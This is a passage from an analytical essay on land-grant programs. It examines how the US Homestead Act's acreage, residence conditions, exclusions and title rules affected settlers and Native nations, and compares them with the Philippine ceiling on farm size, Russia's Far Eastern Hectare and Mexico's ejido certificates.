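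Smith also checked whether homestead sections had done well at the expense of the railroad sections beside them. The test was a regression discontinuity, which compares places just on either side of a boundary where a policy changes. Homestead land just inside the checkerboard was worth less than homestead land just outside it, whereas it would have been worth more if it had gained from its neighbors' losses. One possible reason is that large owners bought up the small farms next to them.

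These results do not contradict the findings on the Dust Bowl. Hansen and Libecap measured how much land each farm operated, while Smith studied how much each owner held. A 5,000-acre estate may be divided into many small farms whose tenants have the same weak incentives to control erosion. Smith's method would also miss much of the harm from blowing sand, because the sand crosses from a homestead to the railroad section next door and lowers the value of both.

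### The Philippine ceiling on farm size

A government can try to prevent concentration by limiting how much land anyone may hold. In 1988, the Philippines set a ceiling of five hectares, gave the land above that limit to landless people and small farmers, and severely restricted their right to transfer it. Adamopoulos and Restuccia (2020), in *Land Reform and Productivity*, estimate that the reform reduced average farm size by 34 percent and agricultural productivity by 17 percent.

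These estimates come from a model of the farm economy in which people differ in farming ability and choose whether to farm and which technology to use. Adamopoulos and Restuccia fitted the model to data on Philippine farms from before the reform, then imposed the new rules and calculated what would change. This separates the effects of the reform from those of weather, prices and everything else that affected farms after 1988.

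The effect of a ceiling on farm size also depends on why large farms were large. In the model, better farmers run bigger farms, so a ceiling moves land from more capable farmers to less capable ones. If an estate was large because of inheritance or political favors, dividing it would reduce output less, and might raise it.

Much of the estimated loss depends on how the land above the ceiling was reallocated. When Adamopoulos and Restuccia reran the model with the same ceiling but let the market allocate that land, the effects were only about a third as large, which implies that farm size fell by roughly 11 percent and productivity by roughly 6 percent. The other two-thirds came from the government choosing the new owners and banning them from transferring the land. These two policies reinforce each other, because a poor choice of owner matters much less if that person can sell to a better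 farmer, so the calculation does not show how much harm the ban would do by itself.

The reform may still have been worthwhile despite lower productivity, because a landless family that receives a hectare may be much better off even if total output falls. The estimate also may not apply to other ceilings, such as those in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which governments introduced under different conditions. The Homestead Act limited only the size of the grant, so owners who had their patents could buy out their neighbors. Banner County's records suggest that this freedom can take decades to have much effect.

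### Equal acres and unequal value

Governments have good reasons to hand out plots of equal size. An official can check a claim for 160 acres against a map, without judging the soil or predicting the rainfall. Applicants can see that everyone is getting the same amount, and they have less to gain from lobbying whoever sets the limits. When Congress began to match plot sizes to the quality of the land, classifying the land held up more than 60,000 applications under the 1916 act. Idaho, California and the Dakotas, which were outside the Enlarged Homestead Act at first, asked to join so that their settlers could have larger plots.

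But grants of equal acreage can have very unequal value. In the invented example, 160 acres earn $800 a year in the wet county and $32 on dry pasture. To match the $800, the government would have to offer 533 acres in the dry farming county or 4,000 acres of pasture. It would have to estimate output for every district and revise the estimates as prices and farming methods changed. It would also have to persuade voters that a family with 4,000 acres had received no more value than a family with 160.

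Sorting land into a few broad classes, as in Powell's plan, would remove the worst differences at a lower cost. Alternatively, the government could keep the plots equal in size and let owners sell, so that farms could grow to a workable size over time. But a family that drew poor land would still get less for it.

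## Residence and use conditions

Homesteaders had to live on their plots and farm them for five years because Congress wanted the land to go to farmers. The residence condition kept investors from amassing plots, as they could at an auction, because a person could live on only one at a time. The conditions also put people in places the government wanted to hold, a purpose Allen and Leonard regard as central to homesteading.

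Officials could not watch every farm, but rival settlers had a reason to, because they could contest a claim if its holder broke the rules. Mattheis and Raz mention a homesteader who almost lost a plot because his family had not moved there. Another claimant's sod house failed the residence test because it had no door, window, stove or chimney.

Claimants paid for the land partly by putting up with these rules. Fees came to $18, against $200 to buy 160 acres, so a homesteader saved $182, or about 164 days' pay for an ordinary laborer in 1860. But a claimant could not mortgage the land before getting title, and could not leave it for a steady job in a distant town. A claimant who gave up also lost the house, the well and the plowed fields, while a buyer could at least try to sell them. Roughly,

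cost of the conditions = wages given up + extra interest + (chance of leaving × money lost by leaving)

Suppose a carpenter could earn $30 a year more in town, pays $10 a year in extra interest for lack of collateral, and has a 40 percent chance of leaving and losing $300 of improvements. (All these figures are invented.) Over five years, the conditions cost the carpenter $150 + $50 + $120 = $320, well over the $182 saved. They cost an experienced farmer with no other trade and a 10 percent chance of leaving only $50 + $30 = $80. The farmer is better off homesteading, while the carpenter would do better to buy land if possible. So even among people who sincerely want a farm, the conditions give those with the best prospects outside farming the most reason to go elsewhere.

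### How many homesteaders finished

Smith and colleagues report that about 40 percent of homesteaders left before they received title and lost everything they had invested in the land. Edwards thinks the share may have been as high as 45 percent. Many earlier historians believed that most claimants failed. The most influential was Fred Shannon, who also calculated that less than a sixth of new farms stood on land the government had given away. Cleveland Review of Books' *Revisiting an Origin Story* (2019) traces how later historians, including Paul Gates, reused Shannon's estimates of the number of farms.

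Edwards, Friefeld and Wingo reworked the evidence in *Homesteading the Plains* (2017) and found that 55 to 63 percent of homesteaders before 1900 obtained title, according to a passage reprinted in Far Outliers' *Better Statistics on Homesteading* (2023). They call this a nearly complete reversal of what scholars had taught for half a century.

Counting completed homestead claims too early can make the completion rate look too low. Yearly totals in *History of Public Land Law Development* show that Minnesota settlers filed 62,379 claims from 1863 through 1880 and completed 27,818 in the same period, or 45 percent. But settlers normally had to wait five years to complete a claim, so someone who filed in 1878 could not normally have finished by 1880. Counting completions from 1868 through 1885 instead gives 39,037, or 63 percent of the claims filed. Even that may be a little low, because claimants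 had up to seven years to apply for title and some paid cash to get it sooner.

The evidence on completion therefore favors Edwards, Friefeld and Wingo, but their estimate of how many farms homesteading created is weaker. They calculate that homesteading accounted for up to 64 percent of the new farms in 17 western states between 1863 and 1900, but they compare the number of homesteads with the number of farms that still existed in 1900. If four homesteaders settled a square mile and one later bought out the other three, the calculation would attribute 400 percent of the area's farms to homesteading. The calculated share exceeds 100 percent in Montana, North Dakota, Oregon and Wyoming. Their estimate that homesteads made up a third of new farmland avoids this problem, although it includes some claims that settlers had not yet completed.

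### Commutation and fraud

Commutation, the option to buy a claim after six months, helped people like the Birkelos who needed a mortgage. It also made evasion easier. A timber company that wanted a plot now needed only someone who would file a claim, appear to live there for six months and hand over the land, rather than someone willing to live there for five years.

Federal investigators studied the practice in 1903 and 1904. According to *History of Public Land Law Development*, 89 percent of the people who commuted their claims in Minnesota's timber belt transferred the land to someone else, as did 96 percent in the mineral belt. Most did so by the day they paid for the land or soon after, which suggests that they had agreed to the sale in advance. They included waitresses, schoolteachers and clerks, and one investigator found that the profits went to whoever had organized the claims.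 In the agricultural belt, only 36 percent transferred their land, and some of those may have been farmers who had honestly changed their minds.

Congress raised the minimum wait for commutation from six months to 14 in 1891, but commutation became common again as settlers moved onto drier land. They commuted 178,592 standard homesteads between 1901 and 1913, and many sold to cattlemen after their farms had failed. *History of Public Land Law Development* notes that Congress ruled out commutation under the Kinkaid Act and later the Enlarged Homestead Act. This did not stop fraud in Nebraska, where ranchers hired people to file claims for them.

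Two other laws required settlers to plant trees or irrigate instead of living on the land. Under the Timber Culture Act of 1873, a settler could get 160 acres by planting trees on part of it, at first 40 acres and later 10. Because trees grow slowly, a claimant could keep other settlers off the land for years while planting little or nothing, and then sell the claim to a newcomer. The Desert Land Act of 1877 offered up to 640 acres at $1.25 an acre to anyone who irrigated them. Congress had already tried the idea in Lassen County, California, where settlers had to prove that they had brought water to the land. But a claimant could plow a dry furrow, call it an irrigation ditch and find witnesses to swear to it. In 1891 Congress repealed the Timber Culture Act and, as *History of Public Land Law Development* reports, required desert claimants to give more detail about their improvements and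 what they were worth.

Estimates of the overall fraud rate vary widely. Edwards, Friefeld and Wingo checked the records of all 621 successful homesteaders in ten Nebraska townships and concluded that at most 8.5 percent of the homesteads involved fraud, and perhaps half that (reprinted in Far Outliers' *Did Homesteading Cause Dispossession of Indian Lands?*). Shannon's figures imply a rate of 22 to 37 percent, and some later historians have said half of homesteads were fraudulent.

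The Nebraska study is the most careful of these, but Edwards, Friefeld and Wingo chose townships where most of the land had passed to homesteaders, in farming country with little timber or ore to steal. They also counted only successful homesteads, so they missed dummy filings that companies never completed. They probably missed most commuted claims too, since the land office recorded those as cash sales. So fraud could have been routine in the forests of Minnesota even if it was rare among Nebraska farmers. *History of Public Land Law Development* places the worst abuse in areas where the government had not put the land up for sale. People could get land there only by claiming to be settlers, so lumber companies had no honest way to buy public timberland.

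### The Osage boundary in Kansas

Conditions might also affect a place long after the original claimants die. Mattheis and Raz tested this in southern Kansas, where the Osage gave up their land in stages between 1865 and 1870. The government was to sell most of it for the tribe's benefit, so settlers could not homestead there and had to pay $1.25 an acre, but they got title immediately. Just outside the boundary, they could homestead. The sales were open only to settlers, in plots of up to 160 acres, so farms started out about the same size on both sides.

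The boundary consisted of straight lines on a map, and Mattheis and Raz found no consistent break in climate, slope or potential crop yields where it ran. They could therefore use a regression discontinuity, comparing places within ten miles on either side. In simplified form, they estimated

outcome = β × (share of the area outside the Osage land) + smooth trends across the map + controls + error

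The smooth trends account for gradual changes, such as land becoming drier toward the west. The controls include distance from Wichita, the region's largest city. β measures the sudden change that remains at the boundary.

In 1990, median housing values were about half a standard deviation lower on the homestead side. If values followed a bell curve, a gap that size would move a place from the median to about the 31st percentile. Rents were lower by a similar amount. In 2000, measured over larger census areas, income per person was about 0.85 standard deviations lower, and the share of adults with a bachelor's degree was 1.6 standard deviations lower. The education gap is so large that it probably reflects more than a few years of residence rules in the 1870s.

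In 1880, household heads on the homestead side were more likely to be farmers than those on the Osage side, as expected under a rule that required farming. The difference at the boundary had faded by 1900, but it grew again after 1910, when the region began to move into manufacturing and other trades. By 1940, among household heads within 35 miles of the boundary, 41 percent on the homestead side worked in agriculture, compared with 28 percent on the Osage side. Wages were also lower on the homestead side.

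Mattheis and Raz think the conditions affected who stayed. Settlers who had bought their land could get through a drought by working in town for a year and still own the farm when they came back. A homesteader who did that risked losing the claim, and so had more reason to leave the region altogether. The homesteaders who remained were either especially good farmers or had little to gain from other work. When manufacturers arrived a generation later, they preferred places with more workers suited to jobs outside farming, and those places then attracted still more firms and workers.

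This may plausibly explain why the gap closed and then reopened, but the evidence is indirect. In 1880, settlers on the two sides were similar in age, sex, race, birthplace and number of children. Mattheis and Raz had no data on their wealth and only poor data on literacy, so they could not observe most of the differences their explanation requires.

Mattheis and Raz also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. Along the eastern part of the boundary, settlers had bought most of the land outside it before the Homestead Act passed, so the two sides had almost the same amount of homesteading. They found no difference in later development there either. This counts against the idea that former Osage land did better simply because it had belonged to the Osage. The test is imperfect because the land outside the eastern boundary was settled earlier, which could itself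 have affected later development.

Wichita is a bigger concern because it began inside the Osage land and later spread across the boundary, so part of the result could come from one city's success. Clyde Cessna, whose parents had a farm on Osage land, opened an aircraft factory in Wichita in 1916, and the industry grew up around it. When Mattheis and Raz excluded everything within 15 miles of the city center, the estimated effect on housing values shrank slightly but did not disappear. When they kept Wichita but removed the detailed controls for it, the estimate also shrank and in some versions was no longer statistically significant.

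To see whether the result held elsewhere, Mattheis and Raz studied counties that settlers were buying up in the decade after 1862. Counties farther from the center of the country's population had more unsold land when the Act passed, and so had more homesteading. Using distance to predict homesteading, they estimate that an extra 10 percentage points of land in homesteads lowered a county's income per person between 1969 and 2000 by about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 in Kansas. Distance had no such effect along the frontiers of much earlier or later decades, which suggests that remoteness alone was not responsible. But they cannot rule out that being settled during the Civil War affected incomes in some other way.

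Both comparisons concern where prosperity ended up. If a company built its factory in Wichita instead of a town 20 miles away, one side of the boundary gained what the other lost, and the country may have lost nothing overall. Mattheis and Raz say they cannot estimate the Act's effect on the whole American economy.

### Price and conditions

Settlers on the Osage land paid more and faced fewer conditions, so the Kansas comparison cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Separating them would also require land that was free without conditions, or that cost $200 and came with the five-year rule. The price may have affected who settled there by keeping out people with no savings. Mattheis and Raz doubt that this mattered much, because the $182 saving was only 11 to 30 percent of what it cost to start a farm, which they put at $600 to $1,600, and buyers on Osage land had a year to pay and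 could get a mortgage. Still, lenders may have been less willing to lend to the poorest settlers, and nobody can check this without data on wealth.

Commutation let settlers pay $200 instead of meeting the conditions for the full five years. The five-year requirement therefore bound only people who could not raise the money or preferred to save it, and its effect depended on the price.

*Property Right Acquisition and Path Dependence*, which compares homesteads with land sold for cash between 1862 and 1940, also finds that homesteading had a negative effect on land use today. But it reports that unobserved differences between settlers cannot explain this effect, which counts against the explanation that Mattheis and Raz prefer. It tests the idea that homesteaders arrived early and then hindered later development.

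On the railroad checkerboard, by contrast, Smith found that homesteads did better than neighboring land. But large landlords had owned much of the neighboring land, while the Osage land went to small settlers. A small farm with a resident owner may be better than a large estate, and better still if the owner is free to leave. The county results fit this explanation less well, since large landowners could buy there too. But Smith compared adjoining square miles of mostly farmland, so his method would miss much of the effect of a town growing up in one county instead of another.

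### The Far Eastern Hectare after ten years

The conditions in Russia's program, described in *"Far Eastern Hectares" Development* (Feoktistova and Zhuravskaia, 2022), concern building and production rather than full-time residence. After three years, holders must declare how they are using the plot, and they must develop it within five. They need a permanent structure, finished or not, with at least 30,000 rubles (a few hundred dollars) spent on it, and any produce must have earned the same amount. They may not sell the plot or rent it out during the term. The rules have changed often, and much of the best-developed land is closed to applicants.

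In June 2026, the Far East and Arctic Development Corporation's *10 years of "Hectare" program* (2026) reported that about 180,000 people had received plots and 38,500 of them, or 21 percent, had obtained ownership or a long lease. Comparing this share with the much higher one under the Homestead Act would repeat the mistake in the Minnesota example, because many of the recipients had held their plots for less than five years.

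The fairer comparison is with people who had received plots by June 2021. Feoktistova and Zhuravskaia give the number of recipients as 80,000 in early 2019 and just over 102,000 in May 2022, so the right figure lies somewhere between. The completion rate is therefore between

38,500 ÷ 102,000 = 38 percent

and

38,500 ÷ 80,000 = 48 percent

This is still somewhat below the American rate, despite much easier conditions. The estimate is rough. The rate is inflated because the official count includes people who took plots in the Arctic, where the program began only in 2021, and anyone who got title early. Paperwork also lowers the rate, so some of the people who have not completed may have met every condition. In 2022, applicants in the Primorye region accused local officials of deliberately delaying their cases to refuse them title later.

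The official count also doesn't show how many plots are in use. Feoktistova and Zhuravskaia surveyed 205 holders in 2019, when none had held their plots for five years. Seventy-eight of them, or 38 percent, were actively developing their land, laying utilities or preparing to move. The article gives 45.6 percent, apparently of a smaller group. The survey reached holders through other holders' contacts, so it may not represent holders in general.

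People who lived in the Far East had about three times the odds of investing in their plots as people from elsewhere, though the estimate is imprecise. Those who had planned to buy land before the program existed had about twice the odds of those who had not. Income made no clear difference. Feoktistova and Zhuravskaia also conclude that people are more likely to invest if their friends have plots, but this is doubtful. They asked people how important friends' plots were and compared those who gave a rating with those who would not answer. The odds of investing were highest among people who rated friends' plots least important.

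The results for locals and intending buyers suggest that some of the program's free land went to people who would have bought land anyway. Feoktistova and Zhuravskaia add that many participants used the program to legalize land they were already using. These participants can easily complete the program, and count as successes, without building or planting anything new. In fieldwork in one of Primorye's most popular districts, the two researchers found that people had developed very little of the land they received.

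Waiting for title can discourage the development that a program requires. One woman in Primorye, who took a hectare to grow wild plants, had spent about half a million rubles on it but was holding back from serious investment until she owned the land, in case the authorities took it away.

### Mexico's ejidos

Mexico's land reform attached a use condition that never expired. From the 1910s the government gave land to rural communities called ejidos, whose members could farm individual plots but did not fully own them. A member who left a plot unused for two years in a row could lose it. A family that wanted to work in a city or in the United States therefore had to leave someone behind to farm.

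Between 1993 and 2006 the government issued certificates that secured ejido members' land rights whether or not they farmed the land themselves. Ejidos received the certificates in different years, so *Delinking Land Rights from Land Use* (de Janvry, Emerick and colleagues, 2015) could compare changes in communities that already had them with changes in those still waiting. Households with certificates became 28 percent more likely to have a member who had migrated. For example, if 10 in every 100 households would have had a migrant without certificates, about 13 would have had one with them.

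The remaining farmers took over land from those who left, so farms became larger and the area under cultivation hardly changed. The old rule had kept people in farming without keeping much more land in use. The certificates also recorded plot boundaries and made it safer to rent land to a neighbor, so ending the duty to farm may not explain all of the migration. A family that moved away could now collect rent on its plot, whereas an American homesteader who left before five years got nothing.

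## Land closed to claimants, and land taken to supply them

No government opens all of its land to claimants, and a grant can lose most of its value if the best plots stay closed. Suppose a district has 1,000 plots. The 50 nearest the town have a road and electricity and would sell for $10,000 each, while the other 950 are remote and would sell for $200 each. If 50 families apply and can choose any plot, each gets land worth $10,000. If the government closes the 50 best plots, 95 percent of the district is still open, but each family gets land worth $200, which is 98 percent less. Opening another 1,000 remote plots would more than double the open area without making the families any better off.

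### What homesteaders could not claim

The Homestead Act covered only "unappropriated" public land that earlier law had already opened to settlers. This excluded town sites, known mineral deposits and land that someone had already bought. In the strips along railroads, the railroad companies owned every other square mile. The government had doubled its minimum price for the rest to $2.50 an acre, and most settlers could claim only 80 acres there until 1879. At official prices, 80 acres there were worth $200, the same as the standard grant of 160 acres at $1.25 an acre. But 80 acres could be too few to support a family in dry country, even near a railroad.

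Homesteaders also chose their land after other people had. According to Allen and Leonard, the government surveyed the land, auctioned what it could, and then opened the rest to both cash buyers and homesteaders. Nobody wanted land that had a negative value to a claimant. Only homesteaders wanted land worth between zero and the minimum price of $1.25 an acre. If the land was worth more than that, they had to register before a buyer did. A 160-acre plot that buyers didn't compete for was therefore worth at most $200.

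Much of the better land therefore went to railroads and to people with cash. Edwards, Friefeld and Wingo write that other federal land policies had "grossly favored speculators and other large operators" (reprinted by Far Outliers, 2023). They see homesteading in eastern and central Nebraska mainly as a partial correction to those policies.

The government closed far more land after 1891, when Congress let it withdraw public land from settlement. It had withdrawn 40 million acres by 1897, and President Theodore Roosevelt later withdrew another 234 million. The combined 274 million acres is slightly more than homesteaders ever received under the Act. In 1910 Congress closed land containing coal, oil, gas and phosphate, and under the newer homestead laws the government generally kept mineral and timber rights.

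These closures were aimed more at people who used homestead claims to get something other than farmland, and they took little from a family that wanted to grow wheat. In a 2021 draft, Allen and Leonard cite the historian Hibbard's report that people had used commuted homesteads to buy forest worth $20,000 for $400.

### The closed areas in Russia's Far East

Russia's hectare program has a much longer list of exclusions. Under Federal Law 119-FZ (2016), officials can refuse a plot on 25 grounds. They must refuse land that somebody already owns or leases, land in special economic zones or Indigenous territories, and land covered by a mining license or an application for one. A plot that partly overlaps a closed area is also ineligible. *Niches of agency* (Fondahl, Filippova and colleagues, 2019), a study of how one region responded to the law, reports that parks, nature reserves and historical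 sites are also closed.

The law also lets regional governments close land inside towns and in buffers around them. A buffer can extend up to 10 kilometers from a town of more than 50,000 people and 20 kilometers from a city of more than 300,000. The draft law imposed these buffers automatically, but after criticism the final version left the choice to the regions (Mironova and Chikildina, 2016, *Specifics of Granting Land Plots in the Far East*). By the summer of 2016, every region except Chukotka had used the power to close some land. Chukotka has only about 50,000 people in total and no city large enough for a buffer.

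The buffers are tiny compared with the Far East, but they may exclude much of the land people want most. A circle with a radius of 20 kilometers contains

π × 20² ≈ 1,257 square kilometers, or about 126,000 hectares

The entire Far Eastern program had given out less land than that, 98,000 hectares to 151,103 people, when the Far East and Arctic Development Corporation (FEDC) published *Over 150 thousand people received land under the “Hectare” program*. The buffer around one large city could in principle have held every plot, though other people already own or use part of any such buffer.

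Recipients use 53 percent of the plots for housing, and people building a house usually want a road, a power line and a job nearby. FEDC looks for places where at least 20 people have taken plots in or within 20 kilometers of a settlement, and public money then pays for infrastructure there. FEDC's *11 agglomerations of “Far Eastern hectares” received infrastructure* reports that 11 such clusters have received roads and electricity. Remote claimants may have to supply their own roads and electricity, which can cost far more than the land is worth.

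### Yakutia and Khabarovsk

Yakutia, officially the Republic of Sakha, is nearly as large as India but has fewer than a million people. Many of them keep horses, cattle or reindeer, or hunt, all of which require large unfenced areas. Protesters feared that outsiders would grab the land and damage it. One official told Fondahl and colleagues that about 95 percent of people who had expressed an opinion opposed the program.

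President Vladimir Putin supported the law, so Yakutia's government assumed it would pass and worked on changing it. The republic proposed 11 amendments, and the federal parliament adopted eight. The number of grounds for refusal rose from 10 to 25, mostly because of Yakutia's proposals.

One of its proposals closed "Territories of Traditional Nature Use", areas where Indigenous groups have some legal protection for herding and hunting. Yakutia had created 16 of these by the end of 2014 but had surveyed and registered only a few, so it was unclear whether the others would be safe from claims. The republic set aside 18 million rubles to fix this. By the end of 2016 it had fully registered 35 territories, at about half a million rubles each. It also created new ones, bringing the total to 59. When the program opened to all Russians in February 2017, these territories covered 59 percent of Yakutia,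 and other protected areas brought the closed share to 62 percent.

The republic also set up its own program, the "Yakut Hectare", which gives residents free use of large tracts of pasture and hayfield for six years. It mainly benefits herders from the Sakha, the republic's largest ethnic group, whom federal law does not count among the small Indigenous peoples it protects. The program also left less land for outsiders.

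In Khabarovsk, a region to the southeast, Indigenous territories instead shrank from 30.7 million hectares to 14.9 million, and an association of Indigenous peoples sued over land lost to hectare grants. Those grants can directly account for very little of the reduction, which was about 160 times the area claimants had received in the whole Far East. Mining and other industry may be the greater danger, because the territories also gave Indigenous groups some protection against industrial projects and a chance of compensation.

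Closing land does not always weaken a program. Yakutia closed much of its land, yet its residents and newcomers received 6,343 plots in 2025, more than in any other region and 37 percent of the Far Eastern total, according to Arctic.ru (2026). Since 2016 about 28,400 people have received plots there, second only to the 40,000 in Primorye. The 38 percent of Yakutia left open still covered more than 100 million hectares, and few people looking for a house site wanted the remote reindeer pasture that the republic had closed.

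Yakutia also did a lot to help its residents claim land. They could apply four months before people from other parts of Russia, and the government held public meetings and opened offices to assist applicants. Some residents may have claimed land mainly to keep outsiders from getting it. The number of plots is therefore stronger evidence that the closures left enough land than that residents had come to like the program.

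### Opening more land

In 2024 the federal government began working with the regions to make more land available. They opened another 843,000 hectares in the first quarter of 2025, according to FEDC's *The “Hectare” Program* (2025), which predicted that thousands of families and entrepreneurs would want it. But according to FEDC's *The results of the “Hectare” program's implementation in 2025 were summarized* (2026), people took only about 13,000 hectares across the Far East and the Arctic in all of 2025. Even if all of those hectares had come from the newly opened land, claimants would have taken less than 2 percent of it.

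The program therefore had enough land overall, but a shortage of good sites may have held it back. The number of recipients rose by 24 percent in 2025, from 17,400 to 21,600, and some of the new land may have been in places where people wanted to live. FEDC gave no breakdown by location, so its announcement does not show whether better sites led to the increase.

Growth then slowed to 7 percent, with 5,981 people receiving plots in the first 100 days of 2026, according to FEDC's *In 100 days of 2026, about 6 thousand people received land* (2026). All of this growth was in the Arctic, where the number of recipients rose from 496 to 1,076 compared with a year earlier. These figures imply that the number in the Far East fell slightly, from about 5,080 to 4,905.

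Mironova and Chikildina cite an estimate that 30 million Russians would consider moving to the Far East permanently for free land. By April 2026 about 163,000 people had received a Far Eastern hectare, and many of them already lived there. Moving is harder than saying yes to a survey because it means finding work and paying for a house, and opening more land does little to help with either.

### Homesteads on land taken from Native nations

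In the American West, by contrast, the government gave too little protection to people who already used the land. It did let squatters stay if they turned out to be on land promised to a railroad, and it gave the company other land instead. Native nations should have had a stronger claim because they had treaties, but the government repeatedly broke or rewrote those treaties. The Crow held 38 million acres under an 1851 treaty and 8 million under another in 1868. Further reductions in 1882, 1891 and 1904 left them with 2.3 million.

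The plots in Oklahoma's 1901 lottery also came from a disputed agreement. In the early 1890s a federal commission tried to get the Kiowa and their neighbors to accept individual farms and give up the rest of their reservation. The Kiowa would not make a deal, so the commission dictated terms. According to the historian Clark, whom Allen and Leonard quote, the commissioners then replaced the partly signed agreement with an altered copy, which was still at least 21 signatures short. Congress ratified it anyway in 1900. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, challenged it in court, but the Supreme Court ruled for the government in 1903, more than a year after the lottery winners had started choosing farms.

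Allen and Leonard base their explanation for the boom in homesteading after 1900 on cases like this. They argue that settlers protected the government's claim to land against lawsuits. Doubts about who owned the land reduced its price, often to less than the $1.25 an acre buyers had to pay, so only homesteaders wanted it. The government could have waited to sell the land until prices rose, but the land would have been empty in the meantime. If their explanation is right, homesteading should have been most common where the government's claim was weakest.

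To test this, they used an 1899 catalogue of about 700 land transfers from Native nations. They classed land as "ceded" if a tribe had received something for it and there was no sign of duress, opposition or a later one-sided change in the terms. They classed it as "taken" if the government had acted alone, paid nothing, relied on an unratified treaty or faced open opposition from the tribe. They then matched these areas to homesteads and cash sales in 16 western states, locating each to within a square mile, and estimated

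chance that a claim is a late homestead = β × taken + controls + error

Here a late homestead is one that began after 1895. "Taken" equals 1 for taken land and 0 for ceded land, so β is the difference between the two. The controls include soil quality, elevation, ruggedness, and distance from streams, railroads and reservations.

| Late homesteads compared with | Late homesteads as a share of all claims compared | Difference on taken land |
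|---|---|---|
| All other claims | 43.6% | +18.5 percentage points |
| Early homesteads | 68.4% | +21.0 percentage points |
| Cash sales after 1895 | 77.9% | +8.4 percentage points |

Allen and Leonard's largest figure, that taken land was 42.4 percent more likely to become a late homestead, comes from the first row (18.5 ÷ 43.6). It partly reflects timing, because land that the government acquired late could not have had early homesteaders. These estimates reduce the problem by leaving out land taken after 1895, but some of the remaining land still became available much later than the rest. The comparison with cash sales after 1895, which shows the smallest difference, is more convincing because both kinds of claimant were choosing at the same time.

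Allen and Leonard tested two other explanations for the boom. If homesteads were an outlet for mass immigration, they should have outnumbered sales by more in counties where immigrants accounted for more of the population growth. If homesteads served the new federal irrigation projects, they should have been more common near those projects. Allen and Leonard found neither pattern. When they controlled for both explanations at once, the effect of taken land became smaller and only marginally significant, which they attribute mainly to losing counties whose boundaries did not match.

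Dryness is harder to rule out as an explanation. Dry land was cheap, so it attracted homesteaders rather than buyers whatever its legal history. The controls do not include rainfall, though they do include latitude and longitude, which capture some of the difference. In Montana, tribes had mostly ceded the mountainous west, while the government took much of the drier plains in the east. The same problem affects the evidence from a 1912 map, which shows where the Interior Department let Montana settlers claim the larger homesteads of the 1909 law. Allen and Leonard calculate that 84 percent of this area was taken land, and read this as a sign that officials steered settlers there. But the law applied to land that farmers could not irrigate, so officials would have chosen much of the plains anyway.

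The evidence about the government's motives is weaker still. Buyers who worried about legal title would have avoided taken land even if no official had thought about future lawsuits. Allen and Leonard point out that when the government sold "surplus" reservation land under the allotment laws, buyers had to live on it, as homesteaders did. But Congress had long used residence rules to keep out speculators. The Lone Wolf ruling also fits the theory poorly. It favored the government in 1903, which gave officials less reason to fear the courts, yet most late homesteading came after about 1910.

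Settlement affected later court cases, whatever officials had intended. In 1977 the Supreme Court ruled against the Rosebud Sioux Tribe in a case about part of its reservation where more than 90 percent of the people and land use were non-Native. One of the Court's reasons was that long control by the state had created "justifiable expectations". But settlement did not always decide the outcome. In 2016 the Court found that land in Nebraska was still part of the Omaha reservation, although the tribe had been almost absent from it for more than 120 years.

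These two cases concerned which government had authority over the land, so they are only indirect evidence about ownership. The Black Hills case is closer to what Allen and Leonard have in mind. The Sioux began litigating in 1920 over land that Congress had forced them to give up in the 1870s. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld their right to compensation, but they did not get the land back.

Edwards, Friefeld and Wingo are more cautious about blaming homesteading. In the passage reprinted by Far Outliers, they write that the government had cleared most Native land titles in eastern and central Nebraska before the Act passed. In Colorado it had done so decades before most homesteaders came, and they put Montana in the same group. This fits much of Allen and Leonard's account, in which most of the taking also came before homesteading. Homesteaders who arrived in 1910 could not have caused a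 seizure in 1877, but their farms could make it harder to undo.

### Who pays for free land

A grant that is free to the claimant can still impose a large loss on someone else. Suppose a plot is worth $500 to a settler and $400 to its previous users, and the government takes it from them for the settler and pays them $100. The settler gains $500, the previous users lose $300 and taxpayers lose $100. The total gain is $100, but a study that followed only the settlers would report $500. If the land had been worth $700 to its previous users, the program would have made people poorer overall, even though the settler still gained $500.

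AI could raise the same problem if its infrastructure displaces people. Data centers and transmission lines need land, water and power, and The Bulwark's *This Land Is Your Land* lists farmers and Native nations among the communities in their way. If the government gave everyone free computing time, people who live beside the data centers could bear some of the burden.

Closing land to claimants can prevent such losses and protect forests and parks that benefit people who will never file a claim. How much land to close depends on whether claimants or the people who already use the land would lose more. Yakutia closed a vast area that mattered greatly to herders and apparently little to most applicants. A city buffer covers much less land but may take away the sites applicants want most. The buffer may still be worthwhile if the city needs room to grow, though a narrower one might be enough.

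Exclusions can also protect businesses. A later Russian amendment, summarized by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), lets regions close conservation areas inside hunting grounds to claimants at the suggestion of the companies and entrepreneurs that manage the grounds. Such closures may protect wildlife, but the managers also have an interest in keeping claimants out.

A government can sometimes keep the valuable part of an asset and grant the rest. The later American homestead laws gave settlers the surface and reserved the minerals underneath for the government. A wheat farmer lost little under this arrangement unless someone came to mine the land.

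## When title passed and whether it could be sold

A government that gives people title to an asset has to decide when ownership passes, how secure it will be, and whether the new owner may sell, lease or mortgage the asset. A program can be generous on one of these points and restrictive on another. Under the Homestead Act, ownership passed only after five years, but it was then very secure, and the owner could sell the next day. A tenant farmer may have a secure right to work a field and pass it on to their children, but no right to sell it. Someone with a voucher for company shares may be able to sell it the day it arrives, yet end up with nothing if the managers loot the company.

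Security of title mostly affects whether people dare to invest in what they hold, while the right to transfer it affects whether they can borrow against it, move away, or lose it in a bad bargain.

### Titles for squatters in Buenos Aires

Families with titles often do better than families without them, but richer and more determined families are also more likely to get a title. A dispute in Argentina offers a way to separate the effect of a title from the effects of wealth and determination.

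In 1981 about 1,800 landless families, organized through a Catholic chapel, occupied some wasteland on the outskirts of Buenos Aires and divided it into small plots. They thought the state owned it, but it was 13 tracts with different private owners. In 1984 the provincial legislature passed a law to compensate these owners and give the land to the squatters. Eight owners accepted the government's offer, while the other five went to court for more money. As a result, some families in the main settlement received title in 1989 and others in 1998, when one of the lawsuits ended. The rest were still waiting years later.

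Galiani and Schargrodsky (2010) compared these groups in *Property Rights for the Poor*. The families could not have known in 1981 which owners would sue, and the plots were next to each other and nearly identical. The comparison had to leave out anyone who moved in after the owners made their decisions. To find out when each family arrived, the researchers asked where they were living when Diego Maradona scored his "Hand of God" goal against England in 1986, which Argentines remember.

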